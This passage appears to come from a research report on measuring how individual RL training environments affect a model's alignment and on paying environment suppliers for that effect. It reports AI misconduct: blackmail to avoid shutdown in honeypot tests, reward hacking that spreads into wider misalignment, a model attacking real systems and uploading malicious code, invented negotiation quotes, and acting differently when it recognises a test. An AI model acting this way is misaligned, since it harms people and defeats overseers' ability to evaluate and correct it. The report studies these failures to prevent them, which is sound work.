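| Similarity to the target behavior | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

On seed 1, similarity seemed to work and size didn't. But when Nautiyal generated a fresh set of rollouts from the same saved model, the similarity figure fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. The original 95% interval, 0.55 to 0.70, covered only the variation within one set of rollouts, so it understated the uncertainty. Models trained with identical settings also varied, producing the word on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

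On all three seeds, the gradient from the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed partly in the same direction as a target built from places where the word occurred in real responses, with cosine similarities of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. When the target instead placed the word at the start of an artificial reply, the similarities were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11, so a target built in the wrong context can mislead. These results are a reason to score individual tokens in long rollouts, as the earlier work on toxic pretraining text did. The evidence is still preliminary, because gradients for producing the same word in similar contexts ought to resemble each other, and the test didn't identify which rollouts had received the bonus.

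The experiment covers one small model, one RL algorithm and one artificial behavior that began in a supervised stage. A text search for "QZXBT", combined with the recorded advantages, would have found nearly all the responsible rollouts. Attribution would be more useful for behavior with no such marker, such as flattery, which the experiment doesn't test. But the methods had trouble even with a behavior that was narrow, visible and deliberately planted. It would therefore be unwise to rely on a gradient score from one RL run without comparing it with gradient size and repeating it on other seeds.

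### What happens when the scores are added up

Adding up an environment's rollout scores cancels most of their independent errors but not a bias toward rollouts with large gradients. Each step score in Nautiyal's experiment was already based on 16 rollouts, and gradient size did as well as similarity there too.

Suppose a coding environment and an honesty environment each supply 1,000 groups of rollouts. Rewards are mixed in 900 of the coding groups but only 200 of the honesty groups. Each mixed group from either environment adds 0.01 points to the estimated effect on honesty only because its answers share a format with the honesty target. Each mixed group from the honesty environment also has a real effect of 0.02 points.

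| Environment | Mixed groups | Real effect on honesty | Spurious part | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 900 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Honesty | 200 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The coding environment gets the higher honesty score without making the model more honest. Ten times as many rollouts wouldn't correct the ranking.

The algorithm determines which environments this bias favors. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so multiplying all of an environment's rewards by ten changes nothing. Under GRPO, the bias favors environments where many groups have varied rewards. PPO implementations often rescale advantages across a whole batch instead, so an environment with rewards from 0 to 10 can produce much larger gradients than one with rewards from 0 to 1.

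Gradient size matters to value because an environment that never produces a gradient can't teach the model anything directly. But it indicates only how strongly an environment changed the weights, not whether the change made the model more honest. A lab could check whether influence scores are biased toward large gradients by calculating the same scores for an unrelated behavior, such as writing in French. If the same environments ranked highest, the scores would mostly reflect gradient size.

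Adding up rollouts also can't remove differences between training runs. If an environment had a strong effect on a behavior with one seed and a weak effect with another, even a precise estimate from the first run would poorly predict the environment's effect on the next model.

### The experiment that would settle it

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared influence estimates with the measured effects of removing whole environments from a language model's RL training. In the nearest test, Liu and colleagues removed random subsets of training data, but they used simulated robots and one environment at a time.

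A direct test could use a small language model and 12 environments. Researchers would choose the coding and honesty tests, the checkpoint rule and the attribution method in advance. They would train on the full mixture with six seeds, estimate each environment's influence, and publish the predictions. Then they would retrain with six seeds, leaving out one environment at a time and letting the new models generate their own rollouts, for a total of 78 training runs. The remaining environments should keep the same number of steps, because an influence estimate doesn't include the benefit of giving them the freed compute.

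With 12 environments, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects would have to be about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level. Variation between seeds would keep even perfect predictions from reaching 1. Their correlation would be only about 0.85 if the real effects had a standard deviation of 1 point across environments and results for the same environment had one of 1.5 points across seeds. Researchers should also rank the environments by gradient size, by the number of groups with mixed rewards, and by a language model's judgment after reading some rollouts. If one of these simpler rankings predicted the measured effects equally well, the influence estimates would have added nothing.

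Some of the environments should be deliberately difficult to value. Two could be near-duplicates, and one could teach skills that another depends on. Another could have a grader that assigns rewards by coin toss. Over 99% of its groups of eight would have mixed rewards, although the rewards would contain no information about the task. A method biased toward varied rewards would probably overestimate this environment's effect, and retraining would show the real effect.

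If the predictions fail, two further sets of runs would help explain why. One set would remove an environment but replay the recorded rollouts from all the others. If the predictions matched these runs but not the ones with fresh rollouts, the method would be missing how the removal changes the data the model later generates. The other set would halve an environment's share instead of removing it. Accurate predictions for halving but not for removal would suggest that the gradients are sound and the error comes from extrapolating too far.

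## Which environments have been shown to make a model better or worse aligned?

In the clearest case, Anthropic dropped one part of the training for Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026 after finding that it had made the previous model, Claude Opus 4.7, less honest. Experiments have found other environments that improve or damage alignment, but the effects depend heavily on the model, the wording of the training prompts and what the model learned earlier. No company appears to have published a leave-one-out value for an environment's effect on alignment.

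### The business training that Anthropic removed

Anthropic removed training in business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, presumably other AI agents that try to cheat the model. It explains in the system card for Opus 4.8 (the safety report that accompanies the model) that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty".

Opus 4.8 behaved better but was worse at business. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. The table shows the final balances at two levels of reasoning effort.

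| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 didn't repeat its predecessor's misconduct, but fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

Removing the training probably doesn't explain the whole drop at maximum effort. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens at this setting as Opus 4.7 did. It therefore had to condense its record of past events more than twice as often, and may have forgotten more. At high effort its balance was still 27% lower, which is probably a better estimate of the effect of removing the training.

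Even that comparison isn't a clean ablation, which would compare two copies of the same model, one trained with the business component and the other without it. Anthropic appears not to have published such an ablation. Opus 4.8 also improved in ways with no obvious link to business, such as a tenfold reduction on a test of overconfidence, so other changes in training may have contributed to its better conduct in the simulation.

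There may have been another downside. In one test, attackers hid instructions in what the model saw while operating a computer. With reasoning on and no extra safeguards, single attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.7. Training against adversarial agents could plausibly have helped Opus 4.7 resist these attacks, but Anthropic doesn't draw that connection. The test had only 14 cases, and Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 in a similar test with a web browser, although the attacks in that test were developed against Opus 4.7.

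The misconduct returned in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, released after Opus 4.8, as a step back toward the earlier models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 made up competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors. Opus 4.6, which came before Opus 4.7, had also behaved deceptively. Either these models had similar business training or other environments can produce the same conduct, and outsiders can't tell which.

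Good conduct doesn't always reduce a model's profits. In six competitive runs, Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. A lab might therefore be able to repair a business environment instead of discarding it, and Anthropic was working on training that would improve business skills without the dishonesty.

### Tools that the model never needed

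*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct published evidence that changing RL environments can improve alignment. The researchers wanted to stop Claude from taking drastic actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. These tests are called honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave. In honeypots, the model usually uses tools, but nearly all the harmlessness environments used to train the Claude 4 models were plain chats in which a user made a harmful request.

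Kutasov and colleagues left the users' requests unchanged but added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. Some prompts described a situation in which helping with the harmful request might seem acceptable. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present, so the environments remained quite unlike the honeypots.

They then applied RL to an early version of Claude Sonnet 4, using mixtures with and without the altered environments. Behavior on the honeypots improved faster when the mixture included the altered environments. The size of the benefit is unclear, because they call it "small but significant" in one part of the post and substantial in another. The requests were the same in both versions, so the benefit must have come from the setting around them. But they added the tools and the new system prompts together, so either could be responsible.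 Liu, Guan and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they added irrelevant details to their games.

### Training on the test, or on something quite different

The best-known numbers in *Teaching Claude Why* come from supervised fine-tuning, not RL. Kutasov and colleagues chose fine-tuning because it let them try many datasets quickly. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas very similar to the honeypots, keeping only examples in which the assistant resisted temptation. They then tried better-written answers to the same kind of dilemma, and finally a dataset in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

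| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, answers that also discuss ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best honeypot result with about 1/28 as many tokens. It also did better on a broader automated audit, in which another AI model probes for many kinds of misconduct. Training on the honeypot-like dilemmas did not produce comparable gains on held-out audits. A lab that used only the honeypot score as its $v(S)$ would have given these two datasets the same value.

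Training on scenarios like the test also ruins the test for later use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so the audit results are better evidence than this comparison.

Most of the value of the advice data came from the answers. In the last preparation step, Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, close to the original 22%. Leaving out a step that improved the questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

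RL has no prepared answers for the model to copy, so such a flaw would probably come from the grader. Two environments with identical dilemmas could have very different alignment values if one grader rewarded thoughtful behavior and the other rewarded refusal alone. Kutasov and colleagues say that using the same prompts in RL had similar effects, but they give no figures for those runs.

### When the problem is a missing environment

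Before running these experiments, Kutasov and colleagues had three explanations for the blackmail. The alignment training might have encouraged it by accident, the capability training might have generalized badly, or the safety training might have had a gap that left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible.

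If they are right, the cause was a missing environment, so no method that scores the environments in the mixture would have found it. Leave-one-out runs could have shown that every existing environment was harmless or even helpful.

The evidence for a gap is reasonable but incomplete. Training a base model on constitution-related documents and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such training lasted through later RL. But a remedy can work without removing the original cause. The RL runs also used only environments that target harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about whether coding or other capability environments had contributed to the problem.

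Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic's standard process is to guess at a cause and run experiments to check it. In the simplest case, when they suspect a particular RL environment, they train a model with and without it. These comparisons would answer this report's question for a commercial model, but their post doesn't give results from any of them.

A later investigation shows how hard it can be to find the cause. A configuration mistake let several Claude models reach the real internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated, and the models attacked real systems. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while insisting that it was in a simulation. Anthropic attributes this partly to "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue its task.

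Anthropic searched training data going back to the Claude 4 models and found no single root cause of biased reasoning. It appeared in RL transcripts but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment environments to RL reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. This is evidence that the added environments are valuable as a group, but it doesn't show which of them helped.

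The company also trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on environments that encourage reward hacking, then gave it a simulated security exercise that it couldn't complete honestly. The variant attacked an outside company's simulated servers in 38% of runs. None of the eight production models tested, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, did so.

### Coding environments with loopholes

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the main study of this danger, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or in documents it trained on beforehand. They then trained it with RL on real Anthropic coding environments where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to pretend to be aligned, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

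Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, ran a small public version of this experiment. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by making the program exit before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and the prompt hinted at these tricks. They trained it for only 24 steps of GRPO, with five runs per condition. Models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned on a set of other tests, such as one in which the model can frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models trained on a version without the loopholes did not become more misaligned.

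The same tasks and flawed grader can do much more or much less damage depending on the prompt. In some runs, Jose and Stastny added a sentence to the prompt telling the model that reward hacking counted as aligned behavior in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. This is a form of inoculation prompting, the technique O'Brien and colleagues used as a comparison.

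They also tried to protect the model earlier, by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after RL it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without them. An exact permutation test gives $p = 0.008$, the lowest value possible with so few runs.

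A second set of documents associated reward hacking with judging the ethics of actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it reasoned this way much more often. Neither the documents nor the RL had this effect alone. An environment's effect on a model's values can therefore depend on associations the model formed before RL began.

The amount of training on a leaky environment may matter less than expected. Once every attempt succeeds by cheating, GRPO stops changing the weights. In the runs with documents, misalignment rose while the model was learning to cheat and then leveled off. Halving the environment's share of training might therefore only delay the damage. An influence estimate taken at the end of the run could also be near zero, because by then the environment would produce almost no gradient.

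### Why similar experiments got different results

Other groups found the same cheating without the same wider misalignment. The UK AI Security Institute reproduced Anthropic's experiment in 2026 with open models. A separate experiment that year used RL alone, with no hints or documents, so the models had to find the loopholes themselves.

| Experiment | Models | How the model learned of the tricks | Wider misalignment |
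|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | An Anthropic model | Prompt or documents | Strong and consistent |
| UK AI Security Institute | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Prompt, documents or both | Present in some runs, weak in others |
| RL alone | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B | Trial and error | Almost none |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Prompt, with or without documents | Clear increase |

In the Institute's reproduction, most of the increase came from a few scenarios. One small Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of attempts with one seed and 39% with another, but its averages over six tests were 12.8% and 10.0%, respectively. In the RL-only experiment, the models also cheated in some new environments but scored close to zero on the same kinds of misalignment test.

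One likely reason is how the models learned about the tricks. A model that reads about them in advance may see them all as "reward hacking", which its pretraining text associates with untrustworthy AI, while a model that stumbles on them one at a time may just learn a set of useful techniques. Jose and Stastny's results support this idea, since their two sets of documents changed what a model learned from the same RL environment.

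The choice of model probably also matters. GPT-OSS-120B showed little wider misalignment in the Institute's experiment, even with hints in the prompt. But both it and Kimi K2.5 became broadly misaligned when the RL-only team fine-tuned them on examples of insecure code. The environments in the RL-only experiment also had many kinds of loophole, some of which required attention to the particular problem, whereas a model in the other open experiments could memorize a few tricks.

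The results differ partly because the studies measured misalignment in different ways. The Institute used a strict judge that counted only clear signs of bad intent. The combined score in *Shallow Beliefs* includes ratings for milder faults, such as doing something "disappointing", so a score of 0.3 on that scale can't be compared with a 10% rate from the Institute's judge. The results also differ on inoculation prompting, which worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues and for Jose and Stastny but showed no clear benefit in the Institute's runs.

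No experiment has varied all these factors separately, so the explanations remain tentative. All four experiments show that an environment with an exploitable grader can teach a model to cheat. That is enough reason to fix the grader, but a lab can't assume that the environment will or won't also make the model broadly malicious.

### Larger models can be safer in one environment and worse in another

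Rewards can also be wrong outside coding. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied environments that reward a model for pleasing simulated users. Half the users wanted good advice, and the other half, whom the researchers call "gameable", could be pleased by harmful encouragement. For example, a trained model replied "Go for it!" to a user who wanted to take up smoking to stay thin.

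They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three environments, using GRPO and three seeds for each combination of model and environment. Their main measure is how much more harmfully a model treated gameable users than other users. The table shows this measure's rank correlation with model size.

| Environment | Harmful behavior | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| Life coaching | Encouraging an existing bad habit | −0.84 |
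| General advice | Encouraging someone to start one | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Echoing the user's views | +0.72 |

The life coaching and general advice environments are very similar, yet larger models did less harm in the first and more in the second. Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general advice environment step by step to find out why. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the positive correlation between model size and harm. When they also stated that certain users were vulnerable, and removed the differences in writing style between the two groups of users, larger models did less harm than smaller ones, as in life coaching.

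Their explanation is that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's wish for approval. Part of the pattern may have a simpler cause. In the general advice and political environments, the model has to infer the type of user from writing style, and small models may score well only because they can't tell the users apart. The measure is a difference between two groups, so a small model that encouraged everyone equally would score zero.

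These results are another reason not to test environments only on a small model. A lab that did so could reject the life coaching environment, which might be fairly safe for its large model, and accept the general advice environment, which might not be. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show what would happen in a commercial model.

Checking the models before training wouldn't have helped much to predict which ones would become misaligned either. The 4-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5 all began the life coaching runs with no measurable difference in how they treated the two groups. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed that way for the first half of training, then became more exploitative than the two versions smaller than it. Most standard safety benchmarks also failed to predict which models would become misaligned. A sycophancy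 test was a strong predictor for general advice (correlation of −0.87), but not for life coaching.

Earlier safety training seems to have protected the larger models. Eshuijs and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models in the life coaching environment before any chat or safety training, and both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. A model that almost never encourages a harmful habit has little chance of being rewarded for it. The harm an environment causes may therefore depend on whether earlier safety training was strong enough.

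### When the score is already zero

An environment can't lower a misbehavior rate that is already zero. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 scored 0% on a test of whether it misreports flawed results, and Kutasov and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots. Even an excellent honesty environment added to either model's training would have a measured value of zero on these tests.

After 100 test episodes without misbehavior, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (the usual 95% bound). If an environment reduced the rate from 1% to 0.1%, detecting the improvement would take about 1,050 episodes with each model, even if there were no differences between training seeds. Such an improvement could prevent a lot of harm in a product with millions of users.

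This floor makes benefits harder to detect than damage. A bad environment can still raise a rate from zero to 10%, which an ordinary test would probably detect. But if several honesty environments are each enough to keep the rate at zero, each has a leave-one-out value of zero. It would therefore be harder for a supplier of alignment environments to prove a benefit than for a critic to prove harm.

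One solution is to start from a model that still misbehaves. Kutasov and colleagues could measure the effect of added tools because they began with an early version of Sonnet 4 and tracked how fast it improved. Their result applies to that early version, and the environment might add less to a model that has already had better safety training.

Harder tests avoid that problem. After the internet incidents, Anthropic built a simulated security exercise that can be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Across eight models, the share of runs with a severely harmful action ranged from 12% to 82%, which leaves room to detect an improvement. But the AI that runs the exercise tries to provoke misconduct, so a 10-point improvement there doesn't mean a 10-point improvement in ordinary use.

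Even a large set of tests can miss important behavior. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal that Mythos 5 was capable of misconduct as serious as the package upload. The company had never tested the model on a security exercise that had both mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution. A training environment that contributed to this behavior would have looked harmless on every test then in use.

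### When the model recognizes the test

Alignment tests are also less informative if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. To measure how well Opus 4.8 could recognize tests, Anthropic asked it to rate how likely transcripts were to be artificial. It easily distinguished fully simulated sessions from real work inside the company, but had more trouble with tests that continued real coding sessions in a sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could tell real records from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7.

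Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. When Anthropic altered Opus 4.8's internal activations to make it less aware of being tested, its behavior changed only modestly. Anthropic also found that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. This speculation didn't lead to an increase in visible misbehavior. But when Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to review the findings, it pointed out that there was no test specifically for a model gaming its training, and Anthropic agreed that it needed better measurements.

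Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the simulated security exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only in runs where it had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. It was right, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real situations. In the original incident, however, the model wrongly concluded that the real internet was fake.

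Comparing models trained with and without an environment can mislead if the environment changes how often the model recognizes tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. If it recognizes half the tests, its measured rate of misbehavior is 5%. If a new environment makes it recognize 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 2%, even though the model behaves the same in real situations. To guard against this, a lab could measure test recognition in both models and give more weight to tests that continue real sessions, which are harder to recognize.

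## Could suppliers be paid for making a model better aligned?

It is mathematically possible to pay suppliers for making a model better aligned. Shapley values, leave-one-out values and influence functions credit an environment with its effect on whatever the outcome score measures, so a lab can use an honesty test instead of a coding test and pay suppliers accordingly. The difficulties are how suppliers would respond to the payments and how much of a model's alignment the tests miss. As of December 2026, no public contract, grant or bounty appears to pay suppliers for the measured effect of their environments on a model's alignment.

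### Combining two values in one payment

Suppose a lab scores each model by its capability plus $\lambda$ times its alignment, where $\lambda$ is the number of capability points the lab would give up for one point of alignment. By additivity, the Shapley payment for environment $i$ is the sum of two payments:

$$\phi_i(v_{\text{cap}} + \lambda\, v_{\text{align}}) = \phi_i(v_{\text{cap}}) + \lambda\,\phi_i(v_{\text{align}})$$

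An environment with a capability value of 10 and an alignment value of −4 earns 2 at $\lambda = 2$ and loses 2 at $\lambda = 3$. The lab can't determine the right $\lambda$ from a training run, because it depends on how much the lab cares about alignment. A large $\lambda$ also magnifies errors in measuring the alignment value. At $\lambda = 2$, the whole payment disappears if the alignment value is −5 instead of −4.

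Because the two parts add together, a lab could pay for capability while a foundation or a government paid for alignment, each at its own price per point. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes a market with prices of this kind. Each buyer states what an increase in accuracy is worth, such as $1,000 per percentage point. The market operator trains the model, charges the buyer for the improvement and divides the money among the sellers of the data.

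In that market, a buyer who bids too low gets noisier data and worse predictions, so the buyer doesn't gain by understating the value of accuracy. An AI lab, by contrast, holds the environments, the training run and the test results, so it could report a low alignment value and still keep the better model. Someone other than the lab would have to run the tests, or at least check them.

### A minimum that capability can't buy off

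With a weighted sum, a supplier can offset a loss in alignment with a gain in capability. At $\lambda = 2$, an environment that lowers alignment by 4 points still earns money if it raises capability by more than 8. A lab that finds this unacceptable could instead set a minimum alignment value, such as −1, and refuse to pay for any environment below it, however much the environment adds to capability.

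The lab could also apply the standard to the finished model. Suppose a coding environment raises capability by 10 points and lowers alignment by 4, while an honesty environment raises alignment by 3 and doesn't change capability. The lab won't release a model whose alignment has fallen by more than 1 point, and it values a releasable model by its capability. Either environment alone is worth nothing. Together they are worth 10, and the Shapley value gives each 5.

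Under a weighted sum with $\lambda = 1$, the coding supplier would get 6 and the honesty supplier 3. The minimum standard gives the honesty supplier more because the lab couldn't sell the coding skill without that supplier's contribution. But if the measured drop in alignment were 1.1 points instead of 1, both suppliers would get nothing. A lab that ties payment to a threshold therefore needs very precise tests when the model is close to it.

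Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a rule like this in reverse in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, setting a minimum for capability while AI agents developed training methods to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy. They disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% interval on any capability test fell entirely below the original model's.

A lab that copied this rule for alignment would be lenient toward environments it had measured imprecisely, because a shorter test gives a wider interval and a better chance of passing. Requiring the whole interval to lie above the minimum would be safer and would give suppliers a reason to want longer tests.

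Chen and colleagues also made it hard for a gain on one alignment test to make up for a poor result on another. For each test, they calculated the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that training had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one test and none on another scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 40%. This complicates payments because a geometric mean isn't a sum, so a supplier's value for the combined score no longer splits into a separate value for each test.

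### Harm raises the price of its remedy

Suppose training a model on environment H alone lowers its alignment score by 6 points. Environment R teaches the model to avoid the bad behavior that H encourages, and training on R alone raises the score by 1 point. Training on both lowers the score by 1 point.

| Order of arrival | H adds | R adds |
|---|---|---|
| H, R | −6 | +5 |
| R, H | −2 | +1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −4 | +3 |

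R's supplier earns three times as much when the mixture includes H. This is reasonable as long as H stays, since R then has more damage to repair. But the supplier also gains when a lab buys a harmful environment and loses when the lab removes it.

The problem gets worse if the lab can't charge suppliers for negative values. A company that sold both environments should owe the lab 1 point in total. If the lab pays for positive values and only withholds payment for negative ones, the company earns 3 points instead. It would have earned 1 point by selling R alone, so the lab would be paying more for a less aligned model.

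A lab could reduce this risk by adding up all of a supplier's values before paying. If H also earned its supplier a payment for capability, the lab could deduct the harm to alignment from that payment. A supplier with no other earnings would need to leave a deposit. The lab should also decide whether to keep H before it divides the credit. Removing H would raise the alignment score from −1 to +1, so H is worth keeping only if the capability it adds is worth at least 2 points of alignment.

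### When it pays to copy

Environments are software, so a supplier can copy one at almost no cost. Suppose environments A and D each score 10 alone and 12 together, so each has a Shapley value of 6. A's owner then sells the lab an exact copy of A under another name. The copy adds nothing to the model, but D is now less likely to come first in a random order. D's value falls to 4.67, and A's owner gets 7.33 in total for A and the copy. With nine extra copies, A's owner would get 9.27 and D would get 2.73.

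Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that whenever returns are diminishing, adding another copy of a product never lowers the copier's total payment under the Shapley value. With more copies, the total rises toward the score the product would get alone, and the first copy brings the largest gain.

Their proof doesn't cover environments that are worth more together than separately. In the earlier example, the file and spreadsheet environments scored 2 and 1 alone but 15 together, and copying the file environment would cut its owner's total payment from 8 to 6. Copying is therefore mainly a danger where environments overlap, as many coding environments do.

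Agarwal and colleagues discourage copying with a penalty. They multiply each seller's Shapley value by a factor that shrinks as similar products enter the market:

$$\text{payment}_i = \phi_i \,\exp\Bigl(-\kappa \sum_{j \neq i} \text{sim}(i,j)\Bigr)$$

Here $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity of two products, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. They set $\kappa = \ln 2$, so each exact copy of a product on the market halves the payment for it. This penalty is strong enough to guarantee that copying doesn't pay, although a much weaker one would suffice in the example of A and D.

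Han and colleagues look for payment rules that discourage copying without measuring similarity. Under the Banzhaf value, which weights every set equally, a supplier who adds $k$ copies of a product receives a total of $(k+1)/2^k$ times the original payment. One extra copy leaves the total unchanged, two cut it by a quarter, and more cut it further. They also propose a "Robust Shapley value", which gives less weight to small sets, where a copied product looks most useful.

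The table shows the effect one copy of A would have under each rule, out of the 12 points that the environments jointly add. The similarity penalty is calculated as if A and D were unrelated.

| Payment rule | A's owner, before and after | D's owner, before and after | Unpaid after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 6 → 7.33 | 6 → 4.67 | 0 |
| Shapley with similarity penalty | 6 → 3.67 | 6 → 4.67 | 3.67 |
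| Banzhaf | 6 → 6 | 6 → 4 | 2 |
| Robust Shapley | 6 → 4 | 6 → 3 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 → 0 | 2 → 2 | 10 |

All the rules except the ordinary Shapley value stop A's owner from profiting, but they leave part of the money unpaid. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable if the market's operator doesn't know who owns what. Suppose two sellers offer identical products and each gets half the money. If one adds a copy, there are three identical products and the operator has to pay a third for each, so the copier gets two-thirds. The only way to prevent this is to pay out less than the full amount.

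Most of these rules also fail to protect the copier's honest rivals. Under the similarity penalty, two sellers of identical products each get a quarter of the total. If one of them adds a copy, its payment falls to a sixth of the total and the other seller's falls to a twelfth. A company could therefore use copies to hurt a competitor, though it would also lose some of its own payment.

Similarity would also be harder to measure for RL environments than for the columns of numbers in Agarwal and colleagues' market. Two suppliers might independently build good honesty environments that are similar, and the penalty would cut both payments. A lab may want that overlap in case one environment has a flaw.

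*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) keeps the Shapley value but uses one outcome score to choose the training data and different ones to calculate the payments.

Labs know which companies they sign contracts with, so they can more simply treat everything a supplier sells as one player in the Shapley calculation. If A's supplier adds a copy of it, each owner still gets 6, and the lab pays out the full 12. The supplier could try to get around this by selling the copy through a second company, so the lab would need to know who owns its suppliers. A competitor could also imitate A with new file names and reworded tasks, and a person would have to judge whether that was copying or honest competition.

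### Harm that inspection misses

Experiments on training data suggest that it isn't enough for a lab to inspect each environment for safety and pay a fixed price if it passes. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that screening a dataset didn't show how much it would misalign a model, although standard benchmarks could catch the misalignment after training. Both results favor paying suppliers for measured effects rather than for passing an inspection.

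Measuring one supplier's data in isolation isn't enough either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that harmful data with little effect by itself can create a backdoor (bad behavior that appears only in response to a certain trigger) once a developer adds clean, contrasting data. They fine-tuned models on fixed examples, so it isn't known how often this happens in RL. Still, a lab should test a supplier's product in realistic mixtures, though an ordinary test may miss the backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger.

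Suppose the lab does find the harm. The bad environment and the clean one each have no effect alone, but together they lower the alignment score by 6 points. The Shapley value assigns 3 points of the drop to each environment, because the two are interchangeable in the calculation. Leave-one-out assigns 6 to each. Both results are correct as measurements, since removing either environment would prevent the harm, but fining the clean environment's supplier would be unfair. Someone has to look at what the environments contain to decide who is at fault.

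### The case for paying

Suppliers build what customers pay for, and they currently earn more by making a model better at office work than by making it more honest. *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post by a member of the safety organization Apollo Research, warns that companies that start with safety work can get "pulled sideways". For example, a company that sells safety evaluations to labs may find that capability evaluations and RL environments are more profitable. The post supports selling safety products only where improving the product also makes advanced AI safer. Paying suppliers for measured alignment would bring those two aims closer together, if the measurement was good.

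There is some evidence that environments aimed at alignment improve behavior beyond the situations they cover. Anthropic's altered harmlessness environments and its added alignment environments both improved Claude's behavior on tests that differed from the training.

Even modest improvements in alignment could make serious problems easier to find. Overseers learn very little from one more lie by a model that often lies about whether it finished a task. If such lies are very rare, overseers can investigate every case and make their monitoring systems more sensitive without getting too many false alarms. More honest models would also be more useful for safety research, where results are often hard to check.

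Critics reply that many products sold as safety environments would mostly make models more useful. An environment that teaches a model to look up facts might reduce false statements, but its main effect could be to make the model a better research assistant. Reporting separate values for capability and alignment would let the lab or an outside funder see which of the two it was paying for. This wouldn't help if the alignment test mostly measured skill, because a model that knows more facts will make fewer false statements even if it is no more honest.

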